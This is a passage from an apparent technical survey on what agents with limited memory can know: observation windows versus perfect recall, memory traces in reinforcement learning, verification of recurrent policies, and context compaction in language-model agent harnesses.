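With N = 3, going from window 3 to window 4 made construction almost 50 times slower. Checking the formula then took another 164 seconds. Belardinelli and colleagues note that the formula they check is meaningful only if the window is at least N. With N = 4, the only window that met this condition took at least 5,000 seconds, and they report no checking time for it.

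The number of reachable states does not explain the difference between the two experiments. The transmission model that took 504 seconds has only 555 reachable states, while the ten-train model with window 3 has about 1.9 billion and took 13 seconds. Belardinelli and colleagues attribute the rise in time within the transmission experiment mostly to the larger state space that a longer window generates, and also to the extra Boolean variables the tool needs. They consider performance manageable in some benchmarks for window sizes up to around 10, but the longest window in their results is 4. Neither experiment checks a formula containing K, so the timings measure how long the tool takes to handle a window, not how long it takes to check knowledge.

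### When a window is as good as a full history

For a fixed set of runs, remembering only the last k+1 observations gives an agent the same knowledge of φ as perfect recall if and only if those observations always determine whether an agent with perfect recall knows φ.

To see why, suppose the window determines whether an agent with perfect recall knows φ, and that such an agent knows φ at some point. It then also knows φ at every other point with the same window, so φ is true at all of them. An agent with only the window therefore knows φ too. Conversely, what an agent with only the window knows depends only on the window. If the two agents always know the same things, the window also determines what the agent with perfect recall knows.

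The window doesn't have to settle whether φ is true. If the full history leaves the question open, the window can leave it open too. The cart that moves between the hall, passage, store and dock is an example. Three light readings are always enough to work out its information set:

| Latest readings | Information set |
|---|---|
| bright, bright | dock |
| bright, dark | passage, store |
| dark, dark | store |
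| dark, dark, bright | hall |
| bright, dark, bright | hall, dock |

For the rule "unlock the lid only if you know the cart is in the dock", the last two readings are enough, because the controller knows the cart is in the dock exactly when both are bright. Knowing that the cart is in the hall takes three readings, because after "dark, bright", the reading before those two determines whether an agent with the full history knows the cart is in the hall or cannot rule out the dock.

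Automata theory provides a general test, which is whether a set of sequences is definite. A set is definite if, for some fixed k, the last k symbols determine whether a sequence of at least that length belongs to it. Kleene introduced definite sets in 1954. According to *Syntactic Complexity of Finite/Cofinite, Definite, and Reverse Definite Languages* (2012), they were the first subclass of regular languages (the sets of sequences that finite automata can recognise) to be studied.

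The knowledge monitor Bollig describes, which accepts when an agent with perfect recall knows φ, is such an automaton. A window of recent observations is enough if the sequences the monitor accepts form a definite set, ignoring sequences the system can't produce.

Iván and Nagy-György (2013), in *On the structure and syntactic complexity of generalized definite languages*, use the smallest automaton for the set to test whether the set is definite. It is definite if and only if no non-empty sequence x leads from p back to p and from q back to q for two different states p and q. If there is such a sequence, the automaton can read it from either state enough times to fill a window of any length. The window then holds the same symbols in both cases, but the automaton is in different states. Because the automaton is the smallest for the set, some continuation leads to acceptance from one state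 and not from the other.

Once the automaton exists, the test can be done in polynomial time, because Iván and Nagy-György show that the problem is NL-complete. Building the monitor takes more computation, because it can have exponentially more states than the system.

### Why one bit can beat every window

Bollig describes a system that produces normal readings until either an error or a harmless event occurs, and then produces normal readings forever. The observer can see whichever event occurs. Let φ be "an error has occurred".

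An agent with perfect recall knows φ from the moment of the error. An agent with a window also knows φ at first, but after k+1 normal readings the error has dropped out of the window. The window then looks the same as it would after the harmless event, or before either event, so the agent no longer knows φ. A larger k only postpones this. In the automata test, the monitor has one state for "error seen" and another for "no error seen", and a normal reading does not change the state.

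If a decisive observation can be followed by any number of uninformative ones while the fact it established remains true, no finite window is enough. This applies to the shuttle that sees its signal once, if the track can be any length. If the number of uninformative observations has a maximum, a window long enough to reach back to the decisive one is enough, but the number of possible window contents grows exponentially with the window's length.

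A single bit of memory is enough here, as it was for the robot that can stand still, if the bit switches on when the error occurs and stays on. A window discards observations by age, even if they still matter.

An agent that has to learn what to store may not find this rule. In *The act of remembering*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) tested agents in a small grid world where they had to reach a cookie. A force usually pushes the agent down when it tries to move up, and a button switches the force off or on. The agent can't see whether the force is on. With one writable bit, it can record the state of the button, and a policy that uses only the current observation and this bit can be optimal.

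Even with the bit, two standard learning algorithms failed to solve the task consistently. Toro Icarte and colleagues explain that an agent can write anything to such a memory, including that the force is off before it has pressed the button. Under such a policy, the bit doesn't carry the information that the force is off. The agents did better with a memory in which they chose whether to store each observation. They could keep an old observation for as long as they liked but could not record one they had never made.

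### Stacked observations in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy from rewards. Engineers often give the policy the last few observations as input, which is called frame stacking.

Eberhard, Muehlebach and Vernade (2025), in *Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces*, study the limits of remembering only recent observations in a T-shaped maze. The agent sees at the start whether the reward is up or down, walks along a corridor, and then has to turn towards it. The window of remembered observations must be as long as the corridor to still include the first one at the turn. Eberhard and colleagues prove that the complexity of the learning problem, measured by the size of the set of functions to choose from, therefore grows exponentially with the length of the corridor.

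As an alternative they propose a memory trace, which is a running average of the observations:

zₜ = λzₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)yₜ

Here yₜ is the current observation written as a vector, zₜ is the trace, and λ (0 ≤ λ < 1) sets how slowly old observations fade. With a suitable λ, the complexity of the maze grows only polynomially with the length of the corridor. In experiments with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, agents with traces handled much longer corridors than agents with stacked frames. In another task, with 11 possible observations, a general linear learner needed 11 weights for a trace but would need 11⁵, or 161,051, for a window of five observations.

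In exact arithmetic, a trace can carry as much information as a full log. Eberhard and colleagues prove that different finite histories produce different traces if λ is a non-zero fraction and the observation vectors are linearly independent. But if two histories share their last m observations, their traces are at most √2 × λᵐ apart. With λ = ½ and m = 60, this bound is about 10⁻¹⁸, smaller than the spacing between 64-bit floating-point numbers near 1. Rounding on a real computer can therefore erase old observations from the trace, much as a window drops them.

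### When short windows earn nearly the best reward

Other researchers have looked for environments where an agent with a short window can earn nearly as much reward as one with a full history. Their theorems assume that recent observations are informative, or that the influence of the distant past fades.

*Provable Reinforcement Learning with a Short-Term Memory* (2022) assumes that the environment is m-step decodable, meaning that the last m observations, with the actions between them, determine the hidden state exactly. An agent with this window knows the current state, so the window is as good as perfect recall. The condition is stricter than necessary, though. The cart doesn't meet it, because even a full log can leave two places possible, but a window of three readings still gives the cart's controller the same information set as the full log.

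*Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022) assumes a different condition, γ-observability. If two beliefs about the hidden state differ by some amount, the observations they predict must differ by at least γ times that amount. An agent that starts from a wrong belief then moves towards the right one as observations come in, so it can compute an approximate belief from recent data alone. *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2022) restates the window length this needs, which grows only with the logarithm of the desired accuracy but can become up to 16 times longer when γ is halved.

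Eberhard and colleagues object that practical environments often violate such assumptions. If an environment has more hidden states than observations, some different beliefs predict the same observations, so no positive γ exists. The cart is one such environment because it has four places but only two readings.

The other approach relies on filter stability, which means that differences between earlier beliefs matter less and less as new data arrive. *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies* (2020) made the link explicit by bounding the loss from using a window in terms of filter stability. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs*, use a strong form of the condition. Let b(h) be the agent's belief after the history h. For some ρ greater than 0, and for any two histories h and h′ followed by the same action a and observation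 o:

distance between b(h, a, o) and b(h′, a, o) ≤ (1 − ρ) × distance between b(h) and b(h′)

Each further step the two histories share multiplies the bound by 1 − ρ. Jordan and Kamgarpour use this to show that the reward lost by forgetting everything before the window shrinks geometrically as the window grows. They also show how to learn a good window policy from a single long run, without knowing the model. For a fixed window length, the amount of data required grows as the inverse square of the target error, whereas earlier results implied the inverse fourth power.

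These guarantees can be very loose. Jordan and Kamgarpour test their method on an environment called Probe, which has two hidden states, using windows of one to five steps. With the constants they give for Probe, ρ is 0.0025, so the window would have to grow by about 1,840 steps to make the bound on the loss 100 times smaller. In their experiments, the learned policies approach the best value for their window length with enough data, and this best value rises as the window gets longer.

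Two later papers extend the approach. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) applies it to several agents learning at the same time, and warns that without further assumptions the relevant information may lie arbitrarily far in the past. *Finite-Time Convergence and Regret Guarantees for Neural Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs* (2026) applies it to neural network policies.

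### High reward without knowledge

A window policy with nearly optimal expected reward may still violate the know-before-acting requirement. Expected reward is an average, so a rare mistake hardly changes it. If a correct action earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, an agent that acts when φ has a probability of 0.999 earns 0.998 on average. But the agent doesn't know φ, because φ is false at some point where the agent has the same local state.

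Jordan and Kamgarpour's assumptions make this gap as wide as it can be. They require that every hidden state can follow every other in one step, and that every state can produce every observation. The prediction step then always gives the complete set of states, and the discarding step never removes any. In their proof of filter stability, they put a positive lower bound on the probability of every state after every observation.

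In such an environment, the only facts an agent ever knows about the current hidden state are those true in all states. Perfect recall doesn't help, because the full history also leaves every state possible. In Probe, for example, probing gives the agent a correct reading of the hidden state 97.5% of the time. The best policy for a short window is to probe once, act on the result for several steps and then probe again. An agent following this policy never knows which state it is in. If an action has a precondition φ that is false in some hidden state, the agent can satisfy G(act → K φ) only by never taking the action.

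Even in environments where knowledge is possible, a good approximation to the belief may not preserve that knowledge. Suppose a dangerous state has probability 0 given the full history and one in a million given only the window. The two beliefs are almost identical and would lead to almost the same expected reward, but only the agent with the full history knows that it is safe.

Adding a safety constraint to the learning problem doesn't close the gap if the constraint is also an average. Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, train window policies to maximise reward while keeping the expected total cost below a limit, with later costs counting for less. They point out that a policy within the limit according to the window model may exceed it in the real environment, because forgetting the past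 also distorts the estimated cost. With l past steps in the window and a discount factor d, their bound on this distortion is:

2(1 − ρ)ˡ / (1 − d)²

If ρ is ½ and d is 0.99, the bound is 20,000 divided by 2ˡ. The total cost cannot exceed 100, so the bound gives no information until l reaches 8. To compensate, an engineer can set the limit in the window model below the real one by the size of the bound. Every policy that meets this stricter limit also meets the real one.

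The real limit still applies to expected cost, so it allows some runs in which the agent acts while φ is false. If each such action costs 1, know-before-acting would require an expected cost of zero. Zaccaria and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply to a limit of zero, because it assumes that some policy stays strictly below the limit, and no policy can have a negative cost.

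## Recurrent policies and knowledge read from the hidden state

A recurrent neural network keeps a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, and updates it at every step. An agent controlled by such a network has no list of recent observations, only whatever the updates have left in the vector. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, write the policy as a function r, which takes the current observation and hidden state and returns an action and a new hidden state:

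r(oₜ, hₜ) = (aₜ, hₜ₊₁)

This is the machine-state update with hₜ as the memory, so the appropriate local state for a recurrent policy is the pair (hₜ, oₜ). The network computes its action only from this pair.

In other designs, the network updates the hidden state with the new observation, then computes the action from the updated state. An analyst could use the updated hidden state alone as the local state. This local state is never finer than the pair of old hidden state and new observation, because the pair determines it, and it may be coarser, because the update can drop part of the observation.

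### Between the current reading and the full log

If the policy is deterministic and always starts with the same hidden state, its hidden state is a function of its past observations. Like any memory computed from past observations, it falls between observational semantics and synchronous perfect recall. Hosseini and colleagues also allow a range of initial hidden states. If the initial value depends on the environment, the analyst has to count it as an observation, because the hidden state may then carry information that was not in any sensor reading.

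Many policies instead give each action a probability and sample from those probabilities. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, feed the last action back into the network together with the next observation. Suppose a robot turns left or right at random into one of two corridors that look the same. Its hidden state can record the turn, so the robot can know which corridor it is in. A log of sensor readings would not contain the turn, so the analyst has to count sampled actions among the observations, along with any other random outcomes the machine stores. The full log is then o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ. For a deterministic policy, the actions add no information to the log because the observations already determine them.

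The equivalence between knowing first and plain safety also holds for sampled actions, if R includes a run for every action with a positive probability. Suppose the agent acts at one point, and φ is false at another point with the same local state. The action has the same positive probability there, so in some run the agent acts while φ is false, and plain safety fails too. But softmax, the usual output layer, gives every action a positive probability at every point, so both requirements hold only if φ is true at every point the agent can reach. If φ is false at some reachable point, an engineer who wants either requirement to hold has to give the unwanted actions zero probability, for example by always taking the action with the highest score.

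### Information that fades

The earlier shuttle, which sees a signal at time 0 and reaches a junction n steps later, could use a recurrent network instead of the stored bit. The network's hidden state is a single number that starts at 0. At each step, the network multiplies the number by 0.9, adds 1 if the current observation is a green signal, and truncates the result to two decimal places. At the marker board, the shuttle enters the junction if the number is at least 0.5. After a red signal, the number stays at 0.

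| Steps to the junction | Hidden state there after green | Enters after green? | Knows it was green (machine-state) | Knows it was green (perfect recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 1.00 to 0.51 | yes | yes | yes |
| 8 to 28 | 0.45 to 0.01 | no | yes | yes |
| 29 or more | 0 | no | no | yes |

Under observational semantics, the shuttle still never knows that the signal was green, even though it retains this information and acts on it when the junction is up to seven steps away.

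An analyst who assumes perfect recall makes the opposite mistake when the junction is 29 or more steps away, and concludes that the shuttle still knows which colour it saw. The shuttle then seems to break the act-when-known requirement. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 helps at distances of 8 to 28 steps. At 29 steps, the hidden state is 0 after either colour, so no threshold can separate the two cases, and an engineer has to change the memory instead.

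Assuming perfect recall can also clear an agent that acted without enough information. Suppose another shuttle has the same fading memory but always enters the junction. If the signal is green and the junction is 30 steps away, an investigator who assumes perfect recall would conclude that the shuttle knew the signal was green when it entered. But the shuttle did not know this, because its hidden state would have been the same after a red signal.

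Experiments suggest that training erases information in a similar way. Lambrechts and colleagues trained several kinds of recurrent network on T-shaped mazes and a mountain-hiking task. They used mutual information to measure how strongly the hidden states were related to the agent's belief about the current state. During training, mutual information rose for beliefs about variables that mattered for choosing the best action and fell for beliefs about other variables. Networks with higher mutual information with the belief also tended to earn more reward.

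The reward determines which variables matter in this sense, and these may not include every variable in a rule. If a delivery robot earns reward only for speed, nothing in its training favours remembering a "fragile" label until it puts the parcel down. Even if its camera recorded the label, its designers can't assume that the robot still knows about it. High mutual information does not establish knowledge either, because it is an average, like expected reward.

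### Real numbers, rounding and noise

If the shuttle's network used exact real numbers, its hidden state after a green signal would always differ from its hidden state after a red one, because multiplying a positive number by 0.9 never gives 0. K depends on whether two local states are exactly equal, so a difference in the hundredth decimal place counts as much as the difference between 0 and 1. Under machine-state semantics, the shuttle would therefore know the colour at any distance, although it would still stop at every junction more than seven steps away.

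A running average of observations can preserve an entire finite history in this way, but may be very hard for a policy to use. Eberhard and colleagues calculate how steep a function of their memory trace must be to respond to old observations. If two histories share their last m observations, a function whose outputs for their traces differ by 1 needs a slope of at least 1/(√2 × λᵐ), where λ sets how slowly the trace fades. For λ = ½ and m = 20, this is about 740,000, so an error of roughly a millionth in the trace can change the decision.

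On a computer, a recurrent network's hidden state of d numbers with b bits each can take at most 2^(d×b) values. The network is therefore a finite automaton, but the limit on its number of states is very high. Even four 32-bit numbers have about 3 × 10³⁸ possible combinations.

Noise in the network's units limits memory further. Maass and Orponen show in *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations* that even arbitrarily small analog noise reduces the power of analog computation to that of finite automata. With Gaussian noise, which has no maximum size, the limit is stricter. Maass and Sontag prove in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets* that a recurrent network with such noise can't reliably tell whether a sequence of 0s and 1s began with a 0. It can recognise only definite sets, where a window of recent inputs is enough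 to decide membership.

In their proof, Gaussian noise can carry the network from any hidden state into any region of a common set, so at each step there is some probability c that the next state does not depend on the previous one. The influence of early inputs on the distribution of hidden states is multiplied by at most 1 − c at each step. If c is 0.01 and the network must be right with probability at least 0.75, only the last 69 inputs can affect the correct answer for sequences at least that long.

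Knowledge is lost even faster than reliable recognition. With unbounded Gaussian noise, any sequence of earlier inputs can lead to almost any hidden state, so the hidden state rules out none of those sequences. The agent can still make good guesses about the past, but it knows nothing about earlier observations beyond what its current observation establishes.

Maass and Sontag also report an earlier result that networks can recognise every regular language if the maximum noise is small enough. Rounding error is bounded, so a network can keep a stored bit despite it, but its update must push values near 1 back to 1 and values near 0 back to 0. The fading shuttle's update moves every value towards 0.

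Precision also affects whether verification is possible at all. Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, study state-space models, which update their hidden state by a linear rule and have become an alternative to transformers for processing sequences:

hₜ = gate(xₜ) · hₜ₋₁ + inc(xₜ)

Here xₜ is the input, the gate determines how much of the old hidden state remains, and inc determines what the input adds. The memory trace has this form, with a constant gate of λ. Alsmann and Lange ask whether any input sequence makes a given model accept, since many safety questions reduce to this one. With unlimited precision, no algorithm can decide this for every model, because a model can keep two counters in its hidden state and use them to check the steps of any computation. The problem remains undecidable even if the number of bits grows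 only with the logarithm of the input length.

With a constant number of bits, the problem becomes decidable and lies in PSPACE. It is PSPACE-complete for models with diagonal gates, in which each number in the hidden state has its own gate. Model checking of compact models under observational semantics has the same complexity, which makes sense because a fixed-precision hidden state is a finite set of on-off variables. The finite-state definition of K therefore applies to such a hidden state, although there are usually far too many possible states to list.

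### Extracting a finite-state controller

In *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020) replace the recurrent network with a controller that has only a few memory nodes. They insert a small network, called a quantised bottleneck, just before the output layer. It compresses the hidden state into B numbers and rounds each one to −1, 0 or 1, which leaves at most 3ᴮ combinations. They then run the modified network on a POMDP model and record how the combination changes after each action and observation. The combinations that occur become the controller's memory nodes, and the recorded changes become its update table.

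Once the controller's choices are fixed, only chance remains in the POMDP, so a model checker can compute the probability that the system meets a temporal-logic specification. If that probability is too low, Carr and colleagues examine the states that cause the failure. If the controller chooses almost at random there, they train the network on more data from those states. If its choices are definite, they allow more memory nodes and extract a new controller.

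In a small example, an agent observes "blue" in three of the five states and has to reach a goal state with probability at least 0.9. A controller with one memory node that always goes up succeeds with probability 1/3. A controller with two nodes alternates between up and down and meets the requirement.

The method handled much larger problems than the two standard POMDP solvers Carr and colleagues compared it with. On a navigation problem with 160,000 states, it took about 8,200 seconds to produce a nine-node controller that reached the target safely with probability 0.98. On a 25-by-25 grid, a 16-node controller had an expected cost of 35, compared with 531 for a controller with hand-designed memory. On a 5-by-5 grid, the extracted controller's cost was 5.91, about 9% above the 5.42 that one solver achieved, so Carr and colleagues' description of their results as within 2% of the optimum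 does not hold for every problem they report.

An analyst can easily work out what an extracted controller knows by listing the POMDP states that can occur with each memory node and observation. For the largest navigation problem, this means checking at most 1.44 million state-node pairs.

The controller's knowledge may differ from the network's, because the rounding can merge hidden states that the network keeps apart. Suppose a shuttle's network has the hidden state 0.9 after green and 0.7 after red, and the shuttle enters only when the state is above 0.8. If the bottleneck rounds both values to 1, the controller can't tell the colours apart and must act the same way after either.

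The update table can also make the controller differ from the network. Two merged hidden states may develop differently after the same action and observation, but the table allows only one next node. The table also has no entry for transitions that did not occur in the simulated runs. The controller can therefore produce runs that the network never would, and the same memory node can carry different information in the two systems.

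Carr and colleagues avoid this problem by making the controller the final policy, so their guarantee applies to the agent that acts. The guarantee would not carry over if an engineer deployed the original network instead. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) also objects that the number of discrete values grows exponentially with the size of the hidden state, which limits the method to small networks.

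### Verifying the network itself

Hosseini and colleagues verify the network without replacing its memory. Their environments can be nondeterministic, and a specification must hold in every possible run. They write specifications in linear temporal logic, whose atoms here are linear inequalities about the environment, such as "the pole's angle is at most π/20". The method requires the policy and the environment to be piecewise linear, which is true of networks with the common ReLU activation. They approximate the trigonometric functions in their benchmarks to meet this condition, so the results hold for the approximated environments.

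Verification is decidable for bounded formulas, which concern a fixed number of steps. The states reachable in t steps are the solutions of a finite set of linear constraints with some integer variables, and the number of variables grows linearly with t. Verification is undecidable in general for formulas with "always" or "eventually", because a recurrent network with real-valued hidden states can simulate any Turing machine.

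For bounded formulas, Hosseini and colleagues combine a fast approximate method with a slower exact one. The fast method, bound propagation through time, computes a lower and an upper limit for each variable at each step. It ignores dependencies between variables, so the limits can be much too wide. In their example, a network's output always stays at 0, but the upper limit rises to 1, 2 and 3 over three steps, so the method can prove that the output is at most 2 after two steps but not after three.

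The exact method, recursive mixed-integer linear programming, gives all the constraints to a solver, which either proves the formula or finds a violation. Limits from bound propagation make this faster because they often show in advance that a unit's input can't change sign, which leaves the solver one case to consider instead of two.

To prove "always φ", the tool looks for an inductive invariant, a set of combinations of environment state and hidden state that contains every starting combination and that no step can leave. If φ is true throughout the set, it is always true. To refute "eventually φ", the tool looks for a run that returns to an earlier combination without φ having been true, since the run can then repeat that loop forever. The hidden state must repeat along with the environment state, because the network may act differently if its hidden state has changed.

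These searches can fail to give an answer, and their running times vary widely. In the Cart Pole benchmark, a policy must balance a pole on a moving cart. For a network with two recurrent layers of 16 units, the tool took 5 to 12 seconds to prove that the pole always stays within each of four angle limits. For a network with one layer of 32 units, two of the four checks reached the time limit of 10,000 seconds. Checking whether a pendulum always reaches an upright position took 2,156 to 6,903 seconds for a network with 20 units.

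The Lunar Lander benchmark compares three tools on a bounded formula that requires the lander's angle to be below π/30 after a given number of steps. The policy has two recurrent layers of 32 units, and the times are in seconds.

| Steps | RNSVerify | Earlier exact method | Hosseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1 | 5.8 | under 0.1 |
| 5 | 8,648.9 | 77.7 | 50.4 |
| 10 | over 10,000 | 1,392.0 | 396.2 |

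RNSVerify converts the recurrent network into an ordinary one that contains a copy for every step, and this network quickly becomes too large. At ten steps, the new method is about four times as fast as the earlier exact one. Its running time still rises steeply with the number of steps, and Hosseini and colleagues found almost exponential growth in a benchmark with two or four agents.

### What a knowledge requirement adds

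Hosseini and colleagues write formulas about the environment but not the hidden states, which they say would be easy to add. Adding them would still not give the logic a knowledge operator, because an atom such as "the hidden state is at least 0.5" depends on only one point of one run, whereas K φ depends on every point with the same hidden state and observation.

The tool doesn't need K to check know-before-acting if φ concerns the present or the past, because an engineer can check the equivalent safety requirement, G(act → φ), over all runs. The engineer only has to make sure that formulas can refer to the action, for example by recording it as part of the environment.

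A plain safety check is not enough if one agent's action depends on what another knows. Suppose vehicle 1 may cross a junction only if vehicle 2 knows that vehicle 1 has priority. This rule is violated if vehicle 1 crosses at one point and lacks priority at another, and vehicle 2 has the same hidden state and observation at both. For a fixed number of steps, a solver could search for the two runs containing these points together, using two copies of the constraints and requiring vehicle 2's hidden state and observation to match. It would also have to compare points at different times, because the same hidden state can occur after different numbers of steps.

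The act-when-known requirement is again harder to check. To find a violation, the solver has to show that no point with the same local state makes φ false, but a second copy of the constraints can only find one point that does.

Approximate methods can also give the wrong answer to questions about knowledge. Bound propagation includes combinations of environment state and hidden state that can't occur. These extra combinations can only make the agent seem to know less, so if know-before-acting holds with them included, it also holds without them. But the act-when-known requirement may appear to hold only because the impossible combinations have made K φ false.

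Leaving out combinations has the opposite effect. If an analyst checks only the first ten steps, φ may be true every time a particular hidden state occurs, so that state seems to guarantee φ. But the same state might occur at step 11 with φ false. Simulated runs can mislead in the same way, however many the analyst collects.

### Which hidden states can occur

To calculate what a network knows, an analyst needs the environment states that can occur with each hidden state. Marzari and Marchesini instead use these pairings to estimate what share of the hidden states possible in a given environment state leads to an unwanted action. They prove that calculating this share exactly is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

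RNN-ProVe records pairs of environment states and hidden states while the policy trains, then trains a classifier on them to predict whether a pair is feasible. It draws random hidden states, discards those the classifier rejects, and tests the policy on the rest. The table gives the average share of hidden states that led to a collision in three navigation tasks. The policies use a GRU, a common type of recurrent layer.

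| Grid | Numbers in the hidden state | All random hidden states | Feasible ones only (RNN-ProVe) | Slower verification method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 4 | 23.87% | 1.42% | 1.44% |
| 8 × 8 | 8 | 21.24% | 13.37% | 13.01% |
| 16 × 16 | 12 | 4.94% | 0.79% | timed out |

On the smallest grid, almost all the apparent failures came from hidden states that the policy could not reach. RNN-ProVe's estimate took less than 0.03 seconds. The slower method took 223 seconds on the smallest grid and 1,051 seconds on the next, and it did not finish the largest within 45 minutes.

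An analyst could also use a classifier of this kind to estimate knowledge, by checking which environment states are feasible for a given hidden state and observation, and whether φ is true in all of them. The result would still be an estimate, because the classifier may wrongly reject a feasible state in which φ is false, and one such state makes K φ false. Even with a million random hidden states, RNN-ProVe's margin of error on the smallest grid was one percentage point at 99% confidence, whereas know-before-acting allows no exceptions. The classifier may also accept pairs that no longer occur, because its training data include exploratory behaviour that the finished policy may never show.

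*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) still lists recurrent policies as an open challenge. Most existing tools check how a network responds to small changes in its inputs over a fixed number of steps, and do not determine which hidden states its own behaviour can produce. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, raise further difficulties because they use operations that are not piecewise linear and process a history of varying length through attention instead of updating a hidden state at each step.

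## What counts as the memory of a language-model agent

A language model keeps nothing between calls, unlike a recurrent policy, which keeps a hidden state between steps. Each call takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces more tokens. An agent built on a language model can therefore remember something only if a program puts it into the input of the next call. This program, which developers call the harness, determines the agent's memory at every step.

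### The agent loop

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes the cycle behind Claude Code, the company's coding agent:

1. The harness sends the model a system prompt with standing instructions, the definitions of the tools it may use, the conversation so far and the user's request.
2. The model replies with text, with requests to use tools, or with both.
3. The harness runs the tools, for example to read a file or execute a command, and adds the results to the conversation.
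4. The harness sends the longer conversation back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool.

The context is everything the model receives in one call. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) shows how it grows when a user asks Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to fix an error in a file. The first context contains the request and the material included in every call. The model requests the file, so the second context also contains its contents. The third adds confirmation that a patch was applied. The model then runs the tests, and their long output takes the context past its limit.

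This limit is the context window. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists one million for a model released in September 2026. Long tasks can still fill a window, so the harness compacts the context, usually by asking the model to summarise its work and then continuing from the summary. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that most harnesses do this when the window is 90–95% full. Inspect, a framework for testing models, starts compacting at 90% full by default and can first warn the model to save content to memory (UK AISI, *Compaction*).

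### Context, files and transcript

An agent's information can be in three places, but only one of them, the context, directly affects what the model does next. The examples in the table come from Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*.

| Store | Examples in Claude Code | When it can affect the next action |
|---|---|---|
| Context | system prompt, messages, tool results, summary | always |
| Files and notes | project files, CLAUDE.md (instructions), MEMORY.md (the agent's notes) | once their contents are in the context |
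| Transcript | a log on disk of every message, tool use and result | normally never, after compaction has removed the original text |

The harness loads some files automatically. At the start of a session, Claude Code puts the first 200 lines or 25 KB of MEMORY.md into the context, whichever is shorter. According to Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, Claude Code reloads these notes and the project's main instruction file from disk after compaction. Instructions for a subdirectory stay out of the context until the agent reads a file there again.

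Tirmazi and colleagues use a cost and time estimate to explain why agents do not go back to the full transcript for every request. Summarizing a history of 800,000 tokens in 100,000 tokens costs $13 at Claude Fable 5 prices, and writing the summary takes about 26 minutes. Most agents therefore make a summary once and carry it forward, even though the original text is still on disk.

In machine-state semantics, the context consists of the memory mₜ, which is the text carried over from earlier steps, and the newest message oₜ. Two runs with the same context give the same probability to every reply, whatever is on disk. If the model writes out reasoning before it requests a tool, the request also depends on that reasoning, so the local state at that moment has to include it.

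### Matching context management to a semantics

Harnesses manage long contexts in different ways, so no single memory assumption fits all language-model agents.

| What the harness does | Appropriate semantics |
|---|---|
| Keeps every message | synchronous perfect recall of what it has shown the model |
| Keeps only the latest messages | bounded-window, if the model's own replies are left out |
| Replaces older messages with a summary | machine-state |
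| Lets the agent look things up in files | machine-state, with knowledge of a file's contents only after a lookup |

Before the first compaction, the context normally contains every message the harness has shown the model and every reply the model has given. The agent then has synchronous perfect recall if each turn counts as one tick. If each tick is a second, the agent may not know how many have passed, because a slow command and a fast one can leave the same text in the context.

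Even a complete context may leave out things that other parts of the system have seen. In an example from Anthropic, the main agent delegates some research to a subagent with its own context. The subagent reads 6,100 tokens of files and returns a 420-token report. The main agent has perfect recall of the report but has never seen the files.

Some harnesses drop old messages instead of summarising them. Tirmazi and colleagues cite an option in OpenAI's Assistants API that keeps only the N most recent messages. Other harnesses drop only one kind of old content. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes clearing old tool results, and Salle and colleagues tested a similar method that keeps about 40,000 tokens of recent results and replaces older ones with a placeholder. Their method still keeps each tool's name and the request the model sent. An agent that used a tool to ask for permission may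 therefore later see that it asked, but not what the user answered.

Summarising fits the update rule mₜ₊₁ = u(mₜ, oₜ). Between compactions, u adds text to the memory, and at the threshold it replaces older text with a summary. The next compaction starts from that summary, so a detail missing from it can return only if the agent observes it again. Some systems combine a summary with a window. For example, the methods in Anthropic's *Compaction overview* can keep the most recent turns word for word.

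OpenAI's *Compaction* describes an encrypted item that carries earlier state and reasoning forward and is not meant for humans to interpret. The definition of K still applies, because it depends on which histories lead to the same item. An analyst would have to identify those histories by testing, as with the hidden state of a recurrent network.

### Knowledge that requires a lookup

A file on disk does not affect the model's next action until its contents reach the context. Suppose two runs are the same so far, except that the user approved a deletion in one and refused it in the other, and a file in each run records the user's answer. Until the agent reads the file, its context is the same in both runs, so it does not know whether the user approved. Reading the file puts the answer in its context. If the file is accurate in every run, the agent may know before reading it that it will settle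 the question.

If an analyst puts the whole disk in the agent's local state, K φ means that the agent could find out φ by looking. An agent that deleted the data without opening the file that records its permission would then count as knowing that it had permission.

Files can also change after the agent has read them. According to Anthropic, Claude Code adds a note to the context when this happens. If these notes always arrive immediately, an agent that has received no note knows the file is unchanged. If a note can be late or missing, the agent knows only what the file contained when the agent read it.

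Salle and colleagues had the harness save the whole history to a file before each compaction and put the file's location in the summary. On three benchmarks, these agents did no better, beyond the margin of error, than agents with only a summary. On PaperBench, where agents try to reproduce research papers, one model's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24, although the test covered only three papers with two runs each. The agents could recover lost details from the file, but those details were not in their context unless they looked them up.

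### How an agent can outlast its own window

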